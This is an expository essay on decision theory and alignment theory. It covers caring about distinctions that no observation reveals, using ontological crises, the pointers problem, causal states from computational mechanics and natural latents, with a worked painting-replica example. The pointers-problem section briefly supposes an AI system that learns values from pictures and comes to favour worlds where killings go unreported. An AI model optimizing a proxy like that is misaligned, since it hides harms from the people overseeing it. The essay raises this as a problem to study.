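# Caring about differences that no observation can reveal

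## World models, utility functions and the cases at issue

Some of the things people value make no difference to anything they will ever observe. A collector may want the original of a painting even when no instrument could tell it from a replica. People may want the crew of a ship to be happy even though the ship will never return or send word, and they may think it matters whether a past event happened even if it left no trace. These concerns raise a problem for decision theory, because a description of the world can predict everything an observer will see and still leave out the differences people care about.

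### Models, observables and latent variables

Decision theory describes an agent by what it believes and what it wants. Its beliefs are a world model, a description of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent can use to work out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Its wants are a utility function, which assigns every possible state or history in the model a number for how good it is. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. The usual defence of this picture is a theorem of Leonard Savage. As *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarizes it, an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility under some world model. The "as if" needs care, because it may be possible to fit a model and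 a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

A world model usually contains more than data. An observable is a variable whose value the observer can receive as data, such as the result of rolling a die. A latent variable is one that the observer infers but never observes directly, such as the die's bias, which no single roll shows. A model's builder has considerable freedom over its latent variables. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts machine-learning world models by the purpose of their internal state, such as predicting what comes next or tracking which entities persist. Each purpose leads to a different choice of what to keep and what to discard.

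Two agents can therefore agree on every prediction and disagree about what lies behind the data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set this up with two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models $M^A$ and $M^B$ give the same probability to every possible set of observations,

$$P[X = x \mid M^A] = P[X = x \mid M^B] \quad \text{for all } x,$$

while their latent variables may be completely different. Their theorems pick out one kind of latent variable, the natural latent, that Alice can always recover from Bob's model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as a first answer to a wider question, whether two models that predict identically must have inner variables that translate into one another at all.

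### Translating a utility function

A utility function refers to the states of a particular world model, so an agent that replaces its model can lose its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent with a classical physics model might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model. Atoms are not basic objects in that model and may not appear in it at all, so the old utility function cannot be applied to it. Before the agent can plan again, it needs a utility translation, which restates the old function in terms of the new model.

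One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's inputs alone, since the set of possible input sequences is the same under every model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximize the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. Such an agent would also care only about its own data, so its goals could not include any of the concerns in the opening paragraph.

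De Blanc instead proposes a method for finite-state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A matrix $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities for each action $x$, and a matrix $A$ holds the sensor-reading probabilities. The old model is $O_0$ and the new one is $O_1$, and both have the same actions and sensors.

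The translation runs backwards, from new states to old ones. A map $\phi$ gives, for each new state $j$, a probability $\phi_{ij}$ that it corresponds to the old state $i$, and the new state gets the average utility of its counterparts:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U_0(i).$$

Everything now depends on finding a good $\phi$. The labels on the states should play no part, and if the two models have the same structure the map should match them state for state. To get as near to this as possible in other cases, de Blanc adds a companion map $\psi$ from old states to new ones and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back. The probabilities should come out close to those the new model gives directly. The sensor readings should agree as well, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$.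 With $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are equal, the best pair of maps minimizes

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

In the worked example, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc found the maps with a simple hill-climbing search, which improves them step by step from a random start, and kept the best of ten runs. In the best run, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, and the new second and fourth cells map to the old second and third. The new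 middle cell is split almost evenly between those two, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second cell and 0.496 for the old third. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

A goal in the interior of the corridor would have translated less precisely. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give the new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, with the middle cell getting about half the full utility. The maps also lose some information. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is fair for the four old cells, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. He calls the approach ad hoc and concedes that the computation is infeasible for large models.

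### The pointers problem

The corridor agent wants something it can see, but human values are mostly about things people can't observe directly, as John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which are latent variables that they infer from the light that reaches their eyes and the vibrations that reach their ears. Often even a perfect reasoner could not complete the inference. It could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, and two people with the same smile may have quite different feelings.

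Values also depend on the true state of these variables, not on anyone's estimate of it. Suppose someone went missing ten years ago, and a friend hopes the person is living happily somewhere but may never find out. Let $\Lambda$ be how the missing person's life has actually gone. Because $\Lambda$ is unknown, the friend has to act on an expectation, $E[U(\Lambda)]$, but the input to the utility function is $\Lambda$ itself, not the friend's opinion about it. Forged letters from abroad would make the friend more optimistic without improving the missing person's life. If the friend had to decide beforehand whether to arrange for the letters, knowing they would be forged, the friend would see no point in them.

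Wentworth argues that an agent can act on a utility function without computing its value, so the function can have inputs the agent will never know. To choose between two actions, the agent only has to know what difference they make, and it can ignore everything the choice doesn't affect. A person can therefore value the happiness of people they will never meet, never think about and do not know exist.

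The pointers problem is the problem of determining which variables in a new world model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the old model that an agent's values depend on. It arises when the agent learns something that changes its model, or when somebody with a different model tries to help. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts, in which case one input to their utility function corresponds to nothing in the world. A helper who keeps the person's own model may predict badly, but a better model may not contain what the person cared about. Wentworth allows that in such cases there may be no "true" value of the utility at all. Relying on what people can report is no safer. An AI system that learned values by showing people pictures of possible worlds might conclude that they object to mass graves in the news, and favour worlds in which nobody reports the killings.

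Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that everything people value belongs to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level, such as the physics of atoms, changes radically. They would also like to be able to say what happens when the high level changes. A model that someone has pared down to what prediction requires could change at the high level too.

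### Predictively idle distinctions

People could have observed many of the things they never observe if they had gone to look. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice will probably never see the result, but the person exists and anyone can measure how they are. Kosoy contrasts this with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to how the world behaves. No experiment can test whether it exists, and an agent with such a goal can be stuck for good. In a small formal example, Kosoy describes two hypotheses that call for different actions even though no observation could tell them apart.

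A definition can make the contrast exact. Fix an observer and a moment, and let $w$ and $w'$ be two possible states of the world at that moment, or two possible histories up to it. The distinction between $w$ and $w'$ is *predictively idle* for that observer if, for every policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) and every finite sequence of later observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$,

$$P(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid w, \pi) = P(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid w', \pi).$$

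To be idle, a distinction must leave the probability of every observation unchanged under every policy, including policies a person never follows. The contents of a sealed letter make no difference to what someone sees if they never open it, but they could open it, so the distinction between one text and another is not idle. A distinction that shifts the probability of a single observation by even one part in a trillion is not idle either.

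For models with hidden states, this can be checked one step at a time. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) defines two states as behaviourally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the current observation and if each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, into the same classes of equivalent states. The corridor shows why the second condition is needed. In the four-cell model, the second and third cells produce the same sensor reading, "at neither end". But one step to the right brings the agent to the visible end of the corridor from the third cell and not from the second, so the distinction between the two cells is not idle.

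Whether a distinction is idle always depends on the observer, so anyone who calls one idle needs to specify for whom. The question of how the crew of the departed ship are doing is idle only for the people who stayed behind, because the crew know the answer.

### Four cases

*The replica.* A copy of an object is so exact that no test could ever tell it from the original. The two differ only in provenance, meaning who made each one, who owned it and where it has been.

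*The region beyond the horizon.* If cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, light emitted now from beyond a certain distance, the cosmological event horizon, will never reach us. Whether there is now flourishing, misery or nothing at all in that region will make no difference to anything we observe from here.

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a ship that leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers have founded a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message from reaching home. Yudkowsky asks whether the voyage would be worth the effort purely for the sake of the people who would live there.

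*The traceless past.* In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky considers the statement that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. The statement is false, but it describes a way things could have been, and nobody will ever be able to test it. The past may also hold more ordinary facts that nobody can test, such as what someone who left no record felt on a particular day.

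The cases differ in what the observer once knew and in what the observer could once have done.

| Case | Did the observer ever have data about it? | Could any action of the observer ever have affected it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect replica | Often yes, while it was still possible to tell which object was which | Yes, for instance by preventing a swap |
| Region beyond the event horizon | No, not about what is happening there now | No |
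| People out of contact | Yes, until contact ended | Yes, until contact ended |
| Traceless past | Perhaps once, but no record or memory remains | Only at the time, and only if the observer was in a position to act |

The right-hand column matters because an agent's choices cannot show how much it values something that none of its choices affect.

Suppose, then, that an agent cares about one of these differences and adopts a world model whose only purpose is to predict its own future data. There are good practical reasons to want such a model. Littman and Sutton (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, showed that predictions of future observations, conditional on actions, can serve as the state of a system, and that the number of predictions needed never exceeds the number of states in the smallest conventional hidden-state model. The general method is to merge all states or histories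 that give the same predictions about the observer's future data, as physicists do when they group past observations into causal states. The result is the predictive quotient of the original model. It represents the painting and its replica as the same state, and does the same for a thriving colony and a ruined one. Must the agent's utility function, once translated into this model, assign the same value to both members of each pair? If not, where in the model could the difference still be represented, and what would justify keeping it?

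## How causal states merge histories that predict the same future

Computational mechanics, a field that draws on physics and information theory, studies how much of a process's past an observer must keep to predict its future. Its central construction, the causal state, is a precise version of the predictive quotient, so it shows exactly when a model drops an event that someone cares about. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved the basic theorems in *Computational Mechanics*.

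### Grouping pasts by their futures

An observer receives one symbol at each time step. At any moment, the symbols received so far form a past $\overleftarrow{x}$, and those still to come form a future $\overrightarrow{X}$. Shalizi and Crutchfield treat both as infinite and assume that the process is stationary, meaning that the probability of any string of symbols doesn't depend on when the string begins.

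A rule for summarizing the past sorts the possible pasts into groups, and the observer remembers only which group $R$ the actual past belongs to. A good rule leaves little uncertainty about the future and takes little memory. Entropy can measure both. The entropy $H[R] = -\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r)$ is the average uncertainty about $R$ in bits, and $H[Y \mid R]$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $R$. Shalizi and Crutchfield call $H[R]$ the statistical complexity of the grouping. It is the average amount of information about the past that the observer has to store.

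No summary can beat the complete past. If $X^L$ stands for the next $L$ symbols, then for every grouping

$$H[X^L \mid R] \ge H[X^L \mid \overleftarrow{X}],$$

because a summary cannot contain information that the past lacks. But an endless past is a heavy thing to carry around, and Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that "we want to forget as much of the past as possible". They call the inequality the Old Country Lemma because it pulls against that wish.

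Their solution is to treat two pasts as equivalent when they give every future the same probability:

$$\overleftarrow{x} \sim \overleftarrow{x}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}) = P(\overrightarrow{X} \mid \overleftarrow{x}').$$

One can build causal states in steps. The first step groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Later steps split these groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. In the limit, each past belongs to exactly one causal state, and all pasts in the same state give the same probabilities for futures of every length.

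The golden mean process, a standard example, produces random strings of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while after a 0 it is always 1. All pasts that end in 1 therefore form one causal state, with probability 2/3, and all pasts that end in 0 form the other, with probability 1/3. Only the last symbol of the past matters for predicting the future, and the statistical complexity is about 0.918 bits.

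How long ago an event happened does not determine whether it matters for prediction. In the even process, 1s come only in blocks of even length, so the observer has to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, and that 0 may be arbitrarily far back. With a coin, no past toss, including the latest, helps predict later ones, so all pasts belong to one causal state.

### Why causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique

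Causal states are sufficient for prediction almost by construction. All the pasts in a causal state give the same probabilities for the future, so an observer who knows the state can predict as well as one who knows the complete past. For every $L$, the remaining uncertainty about the next $L$ observations is the least that the Old Country Lemma allows.

To show that they are also minimal, Shalizi and Crutchfield consider any rival grouping that predicts equally well. None of its groups can mix pasts from two causal states. If one did, the observer would have to predict with an average of two different distributions, and the entropy of such an average is higher than the average of the two entropies. In the golden mean process, an observer who knows the causal state has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next symbol after a 1 and none after a 0, which averages 0.667 bits. An observer who lumps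 the two states together expects a 0 with probability 1/3 every time and has 0.918 bits of uncertainty. So each group of an equally good rival lies inside a single causal state, and anyone who knows the rival's group $R$ can work out the causal state $S$. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, which gives

$$H[S] \le H[R].$$

The uniqueness of the causal states follows from an identity of information theory, $H[S] - H[S \mid R] = H[R] - H[R \mid S]$. If a rival grouping $R$ predicts as well as the causal states $S$, then $H[S \mid R] = 0$. If the rival also has the same complexity, so that $H[R] = H[S]$, the identity gives $H[R \mid S] = 0$. Each grouping then determines the other, so they are the same. All these results ignore sets of pasts with probability zero, which a rival may group in any way.

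The proofs don't rule out models that store more than prediction requires. An observer of the golden mean process could also remember the symbol that appeared a hundred steps ago. This finer model would predict exactly as well as the causal states, but it would take nearly twice the memory. The reason to merge pasts is therefore economy, and Shalizi and Crutchfield appeal to Occam's razor, taking accurate prediction as the goal. In an appendix they add that one can easily devise tasks in which the best rule of behaviour does not use causal states at all. An agent that wants something other than accurate predictions could have a reason to use the extra memory.

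### Events that someone observed and remembers

The epsilon-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. The current causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state, so an observer can run the machine without looking back at earlier symbols. If each future is equally probable after either of two pasts, that includes every future beginning with a 1, so the probabilities still match after a 1 arrives. The same is true of any other symbol, so two pasts that belong to the same causal state will stay merged however many further observations they share.

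Reasoning backwards does not help tell merged histories apart either. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that past and future are independent given the causal state, so for an observer who knows that state, later observations don't change the odds between two merged pasts. This holds even though retrodiction, which infers the past from the future, generally requires a different model from prediction, as Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) point out in *Taxonomy of Prediction*.

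Histories can merge even when the agent observed the events that distinguish them. Crutchfield and Jurgens's *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) states the theory for an agent that watches its environment without acting on it. One of its examples is a biased coin that produces a 1 with probability 2/3. The agent sees every toss and keeps receiving new information, because a 1 carries 0.585 bits of surprise and a 0 carries 1.585 bits. Yet there is only one causal state, so the statistical complexity is zero and the agent stores nothing.

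Crutchfield and Jurgens also define a "degree of meaning" for an observation, which depends only on the causal state it leads to. If that state has probability $P(\sigma)$, the degree of meaning is $-\log_2 P(\sigma)$. It is zero for every toss of the coin. This is a reasonable measure of how an observation affects an agent's expectations, but the news that a painting was swapped and the news that it was not would score the same if both led to the same state, even though a collector would hardly call them equally meaningful.

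A surviving record changes the result. Suppose the collector saw what happened to the painting and wrote it on a slip of paper, and there is some chance that they will read the slip again. That reading would be a future observation with different probabilities under the two pasts, so the pasts belong to different causal states. Even a badly faded slip would separate them, because any difference in the probabilities is enough. The reading could also come much later, because causal states have to predict futures of every length.

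The collector's own memory can work like the slip. If recalling the swap counts as receiving data, the memory is a record that distinguishes the two pasts. If the data come only through the senses, the collector may remember the swap perfectly, but the memory doesn't improve their predictions, so a model that keeps only what prediction requires will drop it.

A record keeps two histories in separate causal states only while someone might still read it. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, describe a delay channel, whose output at each step is the input from the step before. Its causal state stores each input symbol for one step. Once the symbol has been output, nothing later depends on it, so the next state no longer contains it. Similarly, if a slip of paper burned up as soon as someone read it, the model would distinguish histories that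 differed only in what was written on it until the reading, and merge them afterwards.

### The swapped painting

The effect on a utility function is easy to calculate in an example. One day, somebody either swaps a collector's painting for a perfect replica or leaves it alone. The collector sees which and remembers it. Their memory does not count as data, and no record survives that could give them new data, so all later observations have the same distribution either way. Like many people, the collector prefers the original. Having it on the wall has a utility of 10, compared with 2 for the replica. The painting on the wall is the original with probability 0.9.

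The two pasts now belong to a single merged state $m$. Any function on the new model takes $m$ as its input, so it has to give both pasts the same number $v$. A natural way to choose the number is to minimize the expected squared error,

$$0.9\,(10 - v)^2 + 0.1\,(2 - v)^2.$$

The minimum is at the mean, $v = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$, where the error is $0.9 \times 0.64 + 0.1 \times 51.84 = 5.76$. That is the entire variance of the old utility, so the translation loses all of it. In general, the best least-squares translation gives each causal state $\sigma$ the value $E[U \mid \sigma]$, and the variance lost is the average of $\mathrm{Var}(U \mid \sigma)$ over the causal states. This loss is zero only if all the pasts within each state have the same utility, again ignoring pasts with probability zero.

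De Blanc's translation method would weight the two old utilities by how well the two models fit each other rather than by how probable the swap was. If no further swap is possible, the two old states are alike in everything the method compares, so it should weight them equally and give a value of 6. The choice between 6 and 9.2 matters when the collector compares the painting with other things, but not when the collector compares the original with the replica, because both get the same number.

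Some decisions stay the same after the translation. Suppose the collector did not see what happened, and someone offers them something worth 9 for the painting. The painting has an expected utility of 9.2 in both models, so they decline either way. But suppose they saw the swap, and the offer is worth 5. Under the old utility function they should accept, because the painting is worth 2. Under the new one it is worth 9.2, so they refuse and end up 3 units worse off by their original standard.

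The loss is clearest in decisions about the swap itself. Preventing a swap that would otherwise happen is worth $10 - 2 = 8$ units in the old model but $9.2 - 9.2 = 0$ in the new one. A guard who removes a 10% risk of a swap is therefore worth 0.8 units in the old model and nothing in the new one. The collector still believes that guards prevent swaps, but the new model no longer distinguishes the outcome with a swap from the outcome without one.

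The collector could make the guard worth 0.8 again by recalculating the average, but this would require a finer model than the causal states. With a guard on duty the painting is certainly the original, so the merged state $m$ would be worth 10 instead of 9.2. The value of $m$ would then depend on whether there was a guard, which is a fact about the past that $m$ does not contain. The collector would therefore need extra information about the painting's provenance, namely how likely a swap had been. A designer could also require the model to predict value as well as observations, but that model would again be finer than the causal states, because it would keep the two pasts separate.

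A swap that happens once, on a particular day, does not come from a stationary process, so the example falls outside the theorems' assumptions. The calculation needs only the equivalence relation, applied to a single event. Two pasts up to a given day are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything after it. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that most of their results extend formally to non-stationary processes, although they are unsure how much substance the extensions have.

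Later work supports this use of the relation. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, group the pasts of one process by what they imply for another, and they prove that the smallest adequate grouping exists and is unique without assuming stationarity. Let $x$ be the painting's history and $y$ the collector's observations. Two histories $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent at time $t$ if, for every past $y$ and every next observation,

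$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y) = p(y_{t+1} \mid x', y).$$

This version also covers a swap that the collector never saw, because the painting's history no longer has to be part of the collector's data. But it covers only the next step, so today it can't detect a difference that will show up next year. One therefore has to apply the relation again to the complete history at each step.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the observer knows all the probabilities exactly. In practice, an observer has to estimate them from limited data, and would probably merge pasts whose predictions differ too little to detect, such as those that differ only in what a badly faded slip would show. Another assumption is that predictions draw only on the process's own past. If the collector could use a museum archive to find out which painting is which, and might do so, the archive has to be part of the process.

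### Agents that act

So far the observer has only watched. An agent can also open drawers, send paintings to laboratories and ask questions, and what it will see depends on what it does. Barnett and Crutchfield extend causal states to systems that turn inputs into outputs. They keep the principle that "only prediction matters", but the task is now to predict future outputs for given future inputs. If the inputs are an agent's actions $A$ and the outputs are its observations $O$, two histories $h$ and $h'$ of past actions and observations are equivalent when

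$$P(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:}, h) = P(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:}, h')$$

for every possible sequence of future actions, where the subscript $t{:}$ means "from time $t$ onwards". The resulting causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them for each action, form the epsilon-transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that it is sufficient, minimal and unique, with much the same arguments as before.

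The amount of memory the states require now depends on the inputs. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a device whose causal state stores the previous input bit. If the input is always 1, the statistical complexity is zero, because the stored bit never varies. If the input comes from tossing a fair coin, the complexity is one bit.

*AI in a vat* (2025) describes the epsilon-transducer as the unique smallest world model that an agent could compute in real time. An agent that predicts optimally must eventually refine its beliefs to this model, whatever world model it uses. The epsilon-transducer therefore marks the limit of what an agent can learn about its environment through a given interface, meaning a particular set of actions and observations. The limit changes if the interface does. If the collector acquires an instrument that can tell the painting from the copy, the two are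 no longer equivalent, but by definition no such instrument exists for a perfect replica.

In the slip of paper example, suppose the collector is free to open the drawer but never will. Whether the two pasts merge depends on which actions the model has to cover. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish several possibilities in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. Their environment model is the epsilon-transducer, which covers every sequence of actions, including those that open the drawer. It therefore keeps the two pasts separate, as does the definition of a predictively idle distinction.

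Baltieri and colleagues also define a joint model, which predicts the actions and observations that will occur when a given agent interacts with a given environment. From it they derive a restricted environment model, which makes predictions only for actions the agent has a positive probability of taking and returns a failure symbol for any other action. Both models merge the two pasts if the collector never opens the drawer and behaves the same way after each, even though a readable record exists. If the collector would sell a known replica but keep the original, the later actions differ, so both models separate the pasts. But the collector can act on the difference only while remembering it.

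The saving in memory can be very large. In one example, an agent takes noisy readings of a hidden bit, which it can either reset at random or hold fixed. A long run of holds would let it gather more and more evidence, and each amount of evidence leads to different predictions, so the full environment model needs infinitely many states. But this agent never holds the bit for more than two steps before resetting it, so the joint model has only five causal states, and the restricted environment model has six, including one for failures.

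Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's actual behaviour may not represent how the environment would respond to other behaviour. If the collector never looks in the drawer, such a model could merge the original with the replica even though an observation could tell them apart. If the collector later decided to look, the model would return only the failure symbol.

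## What natural latents guarantee about translation, and what they do not

An agent that builds its own model can keep a painting's provenance in it if it is willing to use the extra memory. It has less control when it has to state its values in someone else's model. Wentworth and Lorell ask which of Alice's latent variables she can be sure of recovering from Bob's model, whatever latents he uses, if the two models make the same predictions. Roughly, the world has to contain at least two separate records of the variable. This excludes every distinction that never left a record, and also many that do affect predictions.

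### Mediation and redundancy

Besides agreeing on the observables' probabilities, Alice and Bob have to agree on some way to divide the observables into parts $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as measurements made in two places or at two times. They may disagree about any observables outside these parts.

A latent variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the two parts if they are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

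The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because someone who knew the bias could learn nothing about one set from the other. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate, since people usually build latent variable models to explain why different parts of the data are related.

A variable is *redundant* if each part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may be enough to tell the bicycle's colour. In practice one part usually leaves a little doubt, so the approximate condition requires only that the remaining uncertainties, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$, be small.

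A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Two well-separated chunks of the gas each contain a great many molecules, so either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which makes the temperature redundant. It is also a mediator because the molecules move chaotically, so once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about the details of the other. A physicist with a completely different theory of gases would still need some latent variable to explain why the chunks match, and one could work out the temperature from that variable.

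### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The claim about the physicist is an instance of a general theorem. Any mediator $\Lambda$ determines any redundant variable $R$, because all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to go through $\Lambda$, and $R$ is part of that information.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but there is also a short proof in terms of entropy, along the lines of *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*. Write $I(Y; Z \mid \Lambda)$ for the number of bits that $Y$ provides about $Z$ to someone who already knows $\Lambda$. Then

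$$\begin{aligned}
H(R \mid \Lambda) &= I(R; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1, \Lambda) \\
&\le I(R, X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1) \\
&= I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(R; X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1) \\
&\le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_2) + H(R \mid X_1).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because $R$ and $X_2$ together provide at least as much information as $R$ alone, and because also knowing $\Lambda$ can't increase the average uncertainty about $R$. The last line holds because nothing can provide more information about $R$ than there is uncertainty about it. If $\Lambda$ mediates exactly, the first term of the result is zero, and if $R$ is exactly redundant, so are the other two. In the approximate case, with a mediation error of $\epsilon_{med}$ and a redundancy error of at most $\epsilon_{red}$ for each part, the uncertainty about $R$ is at most $\epsilon_{med}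 + 2\epsilon_{red}$.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), and then does the same again. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median, since the two medians rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair. The general bound on the uncertainty about the first median is therefore 0.12 bits for someone who knows the bias. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers that bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

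### When translation is guaranteed

Half of Wentworth and Lorell's main result now follows. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, which is a mediator, determines it.

Conversely, no other latent comes with this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable. Given $X_1$, nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain, so it is trivially independent of $X_2$, and $X_1$ is therefore a mediator. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever mediator Bob uses, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so Alice's latent must also be a function of $X_2$ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

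The theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out that without this assumption a constant would also meet the requirement, because every model determines a constant. The assumption matters less for a variable that somebody cares about. The collector wants to know whether the painting is the original, and that fact doesn't have to explain every correlation in the data. The two halves of the proof show that each of Bob's possible latents determines a variable if and only if the variable is redundant, whether or not it mediates, so redundancy is the condition to check.

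### Provenance with no certificate, one or two

Let $V$ be a bit indicating whether the painting on the collector's wall is the original or the replica, each with probability 1/2. As before, the original is worth 10 and the replica 2.

If no observable depends on $V$, then $H(V \mid X_1)$ and $H(V \mid X_2)$ are both 1 bit, the largest possible failure of redundancy. The upper bound on the uncertainty about $V$ that remains given Bob's latent is then at least 2 bits, which is uninformative because $V$ has only 1 bit of entropy.

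Suppose there is a certificate that is always right. Let $X_1$ be its text and $X_2$ the look of the painting, which is the same in either case. The certificate determines $V$, but the look of the painting leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about $V$, so redundancy fails again. Bob might use the look of the painting as a latent, and no one could recover $V$ from that. But $V$ is still useful for prediction here, because if the collector reads the certificate and puts it back in the drawer, $V$ predicts exactly what a second reading will show.

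How Alice and Bob divide the observables matters a great deal here. If they agreed to treat each reading of the certificate as a separate observable, $V$ would be redundant across the two readings. Bob would then need a latent that explains why the readings match, and any such latent would determine $V$.

A second certificate improves matters without any change in the division. Suppose the first certificate is always right and the second agrees with it 99% of the time. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the two texts, the first leaves no uncertainty about $V$, and the second leaves

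$$H(V \mid X_2) = -0.01 \log_2 0.01 - 0.99 \log_2 0.99 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}.$$

$V$ also mediates exactly, because it determines what the first certificate contains. It is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any mediator Bob uses leaves at most 0.081 bits of uncertainty about $V$.

This also limits the damage to the utility function. For a fair bit, the best least-squares translation loses a share of the utility's variance no larger than the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the loss is at most about 8%. Merging the two histories into one state loses all of the variance. If Bob's latent is just the second certificate, a painting it describes as the original gets a value of 9.92 and one it describes as a replica gets 2.08, and the translation loses about 4% of the variance.

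Having more than one record is not always enough. The certificate could be encrypted, with the key in another drawer. If the key is random, neither the encrypted certificate nor the key alone provides any information about $V$, but together they determine it.

| What the two observables contain | $H(V \mid X_1)$ | $H(V \mid X_2)$ | Is $V$ predictively idle? | Is translation guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
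| No information about $V$ | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| One certificate, and the look of the painting | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| A certificate in cipher, and its key | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Two certificates that agree 99% of the time | 0 | 0.081 | No | Yes, to within 0.081 bits |
| Two perfect certificates | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

The table assumes that someone may still read the certificates, but the theorem does not require the observables to lie in the future. Suppose the collector reads two perfect certificates and then both burn, leaving no trace. $V$ no longer helps the collector predict future observations, so a predictive quotient can drop it, and the causal states merge the two histories. But $V$ is still redundant across the two past readings, so any model with a latent that explains why those readings matched still determines $V$.

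Relying on certificates is risky, however, because the figure of 0.081 bits holds for the probabilities on which Alice and Bob agreed, and their own actions can change those probabilities. If Bob has two false certificates printed that match perfectly, a utility function that has come to depend on the certificates would assign this a high value. Similarly, a careless helper might send forged letters to the missing person's friend.

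### Noise and disagreement

Real records are noisy, and noise destroys exact natural latents. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the mediation and redundancy conditions to older measures of common information. Mediation corresponds to Wyner's measure, and redundancy to Gács and Körner's. Typical distributions have no exact natural latent.

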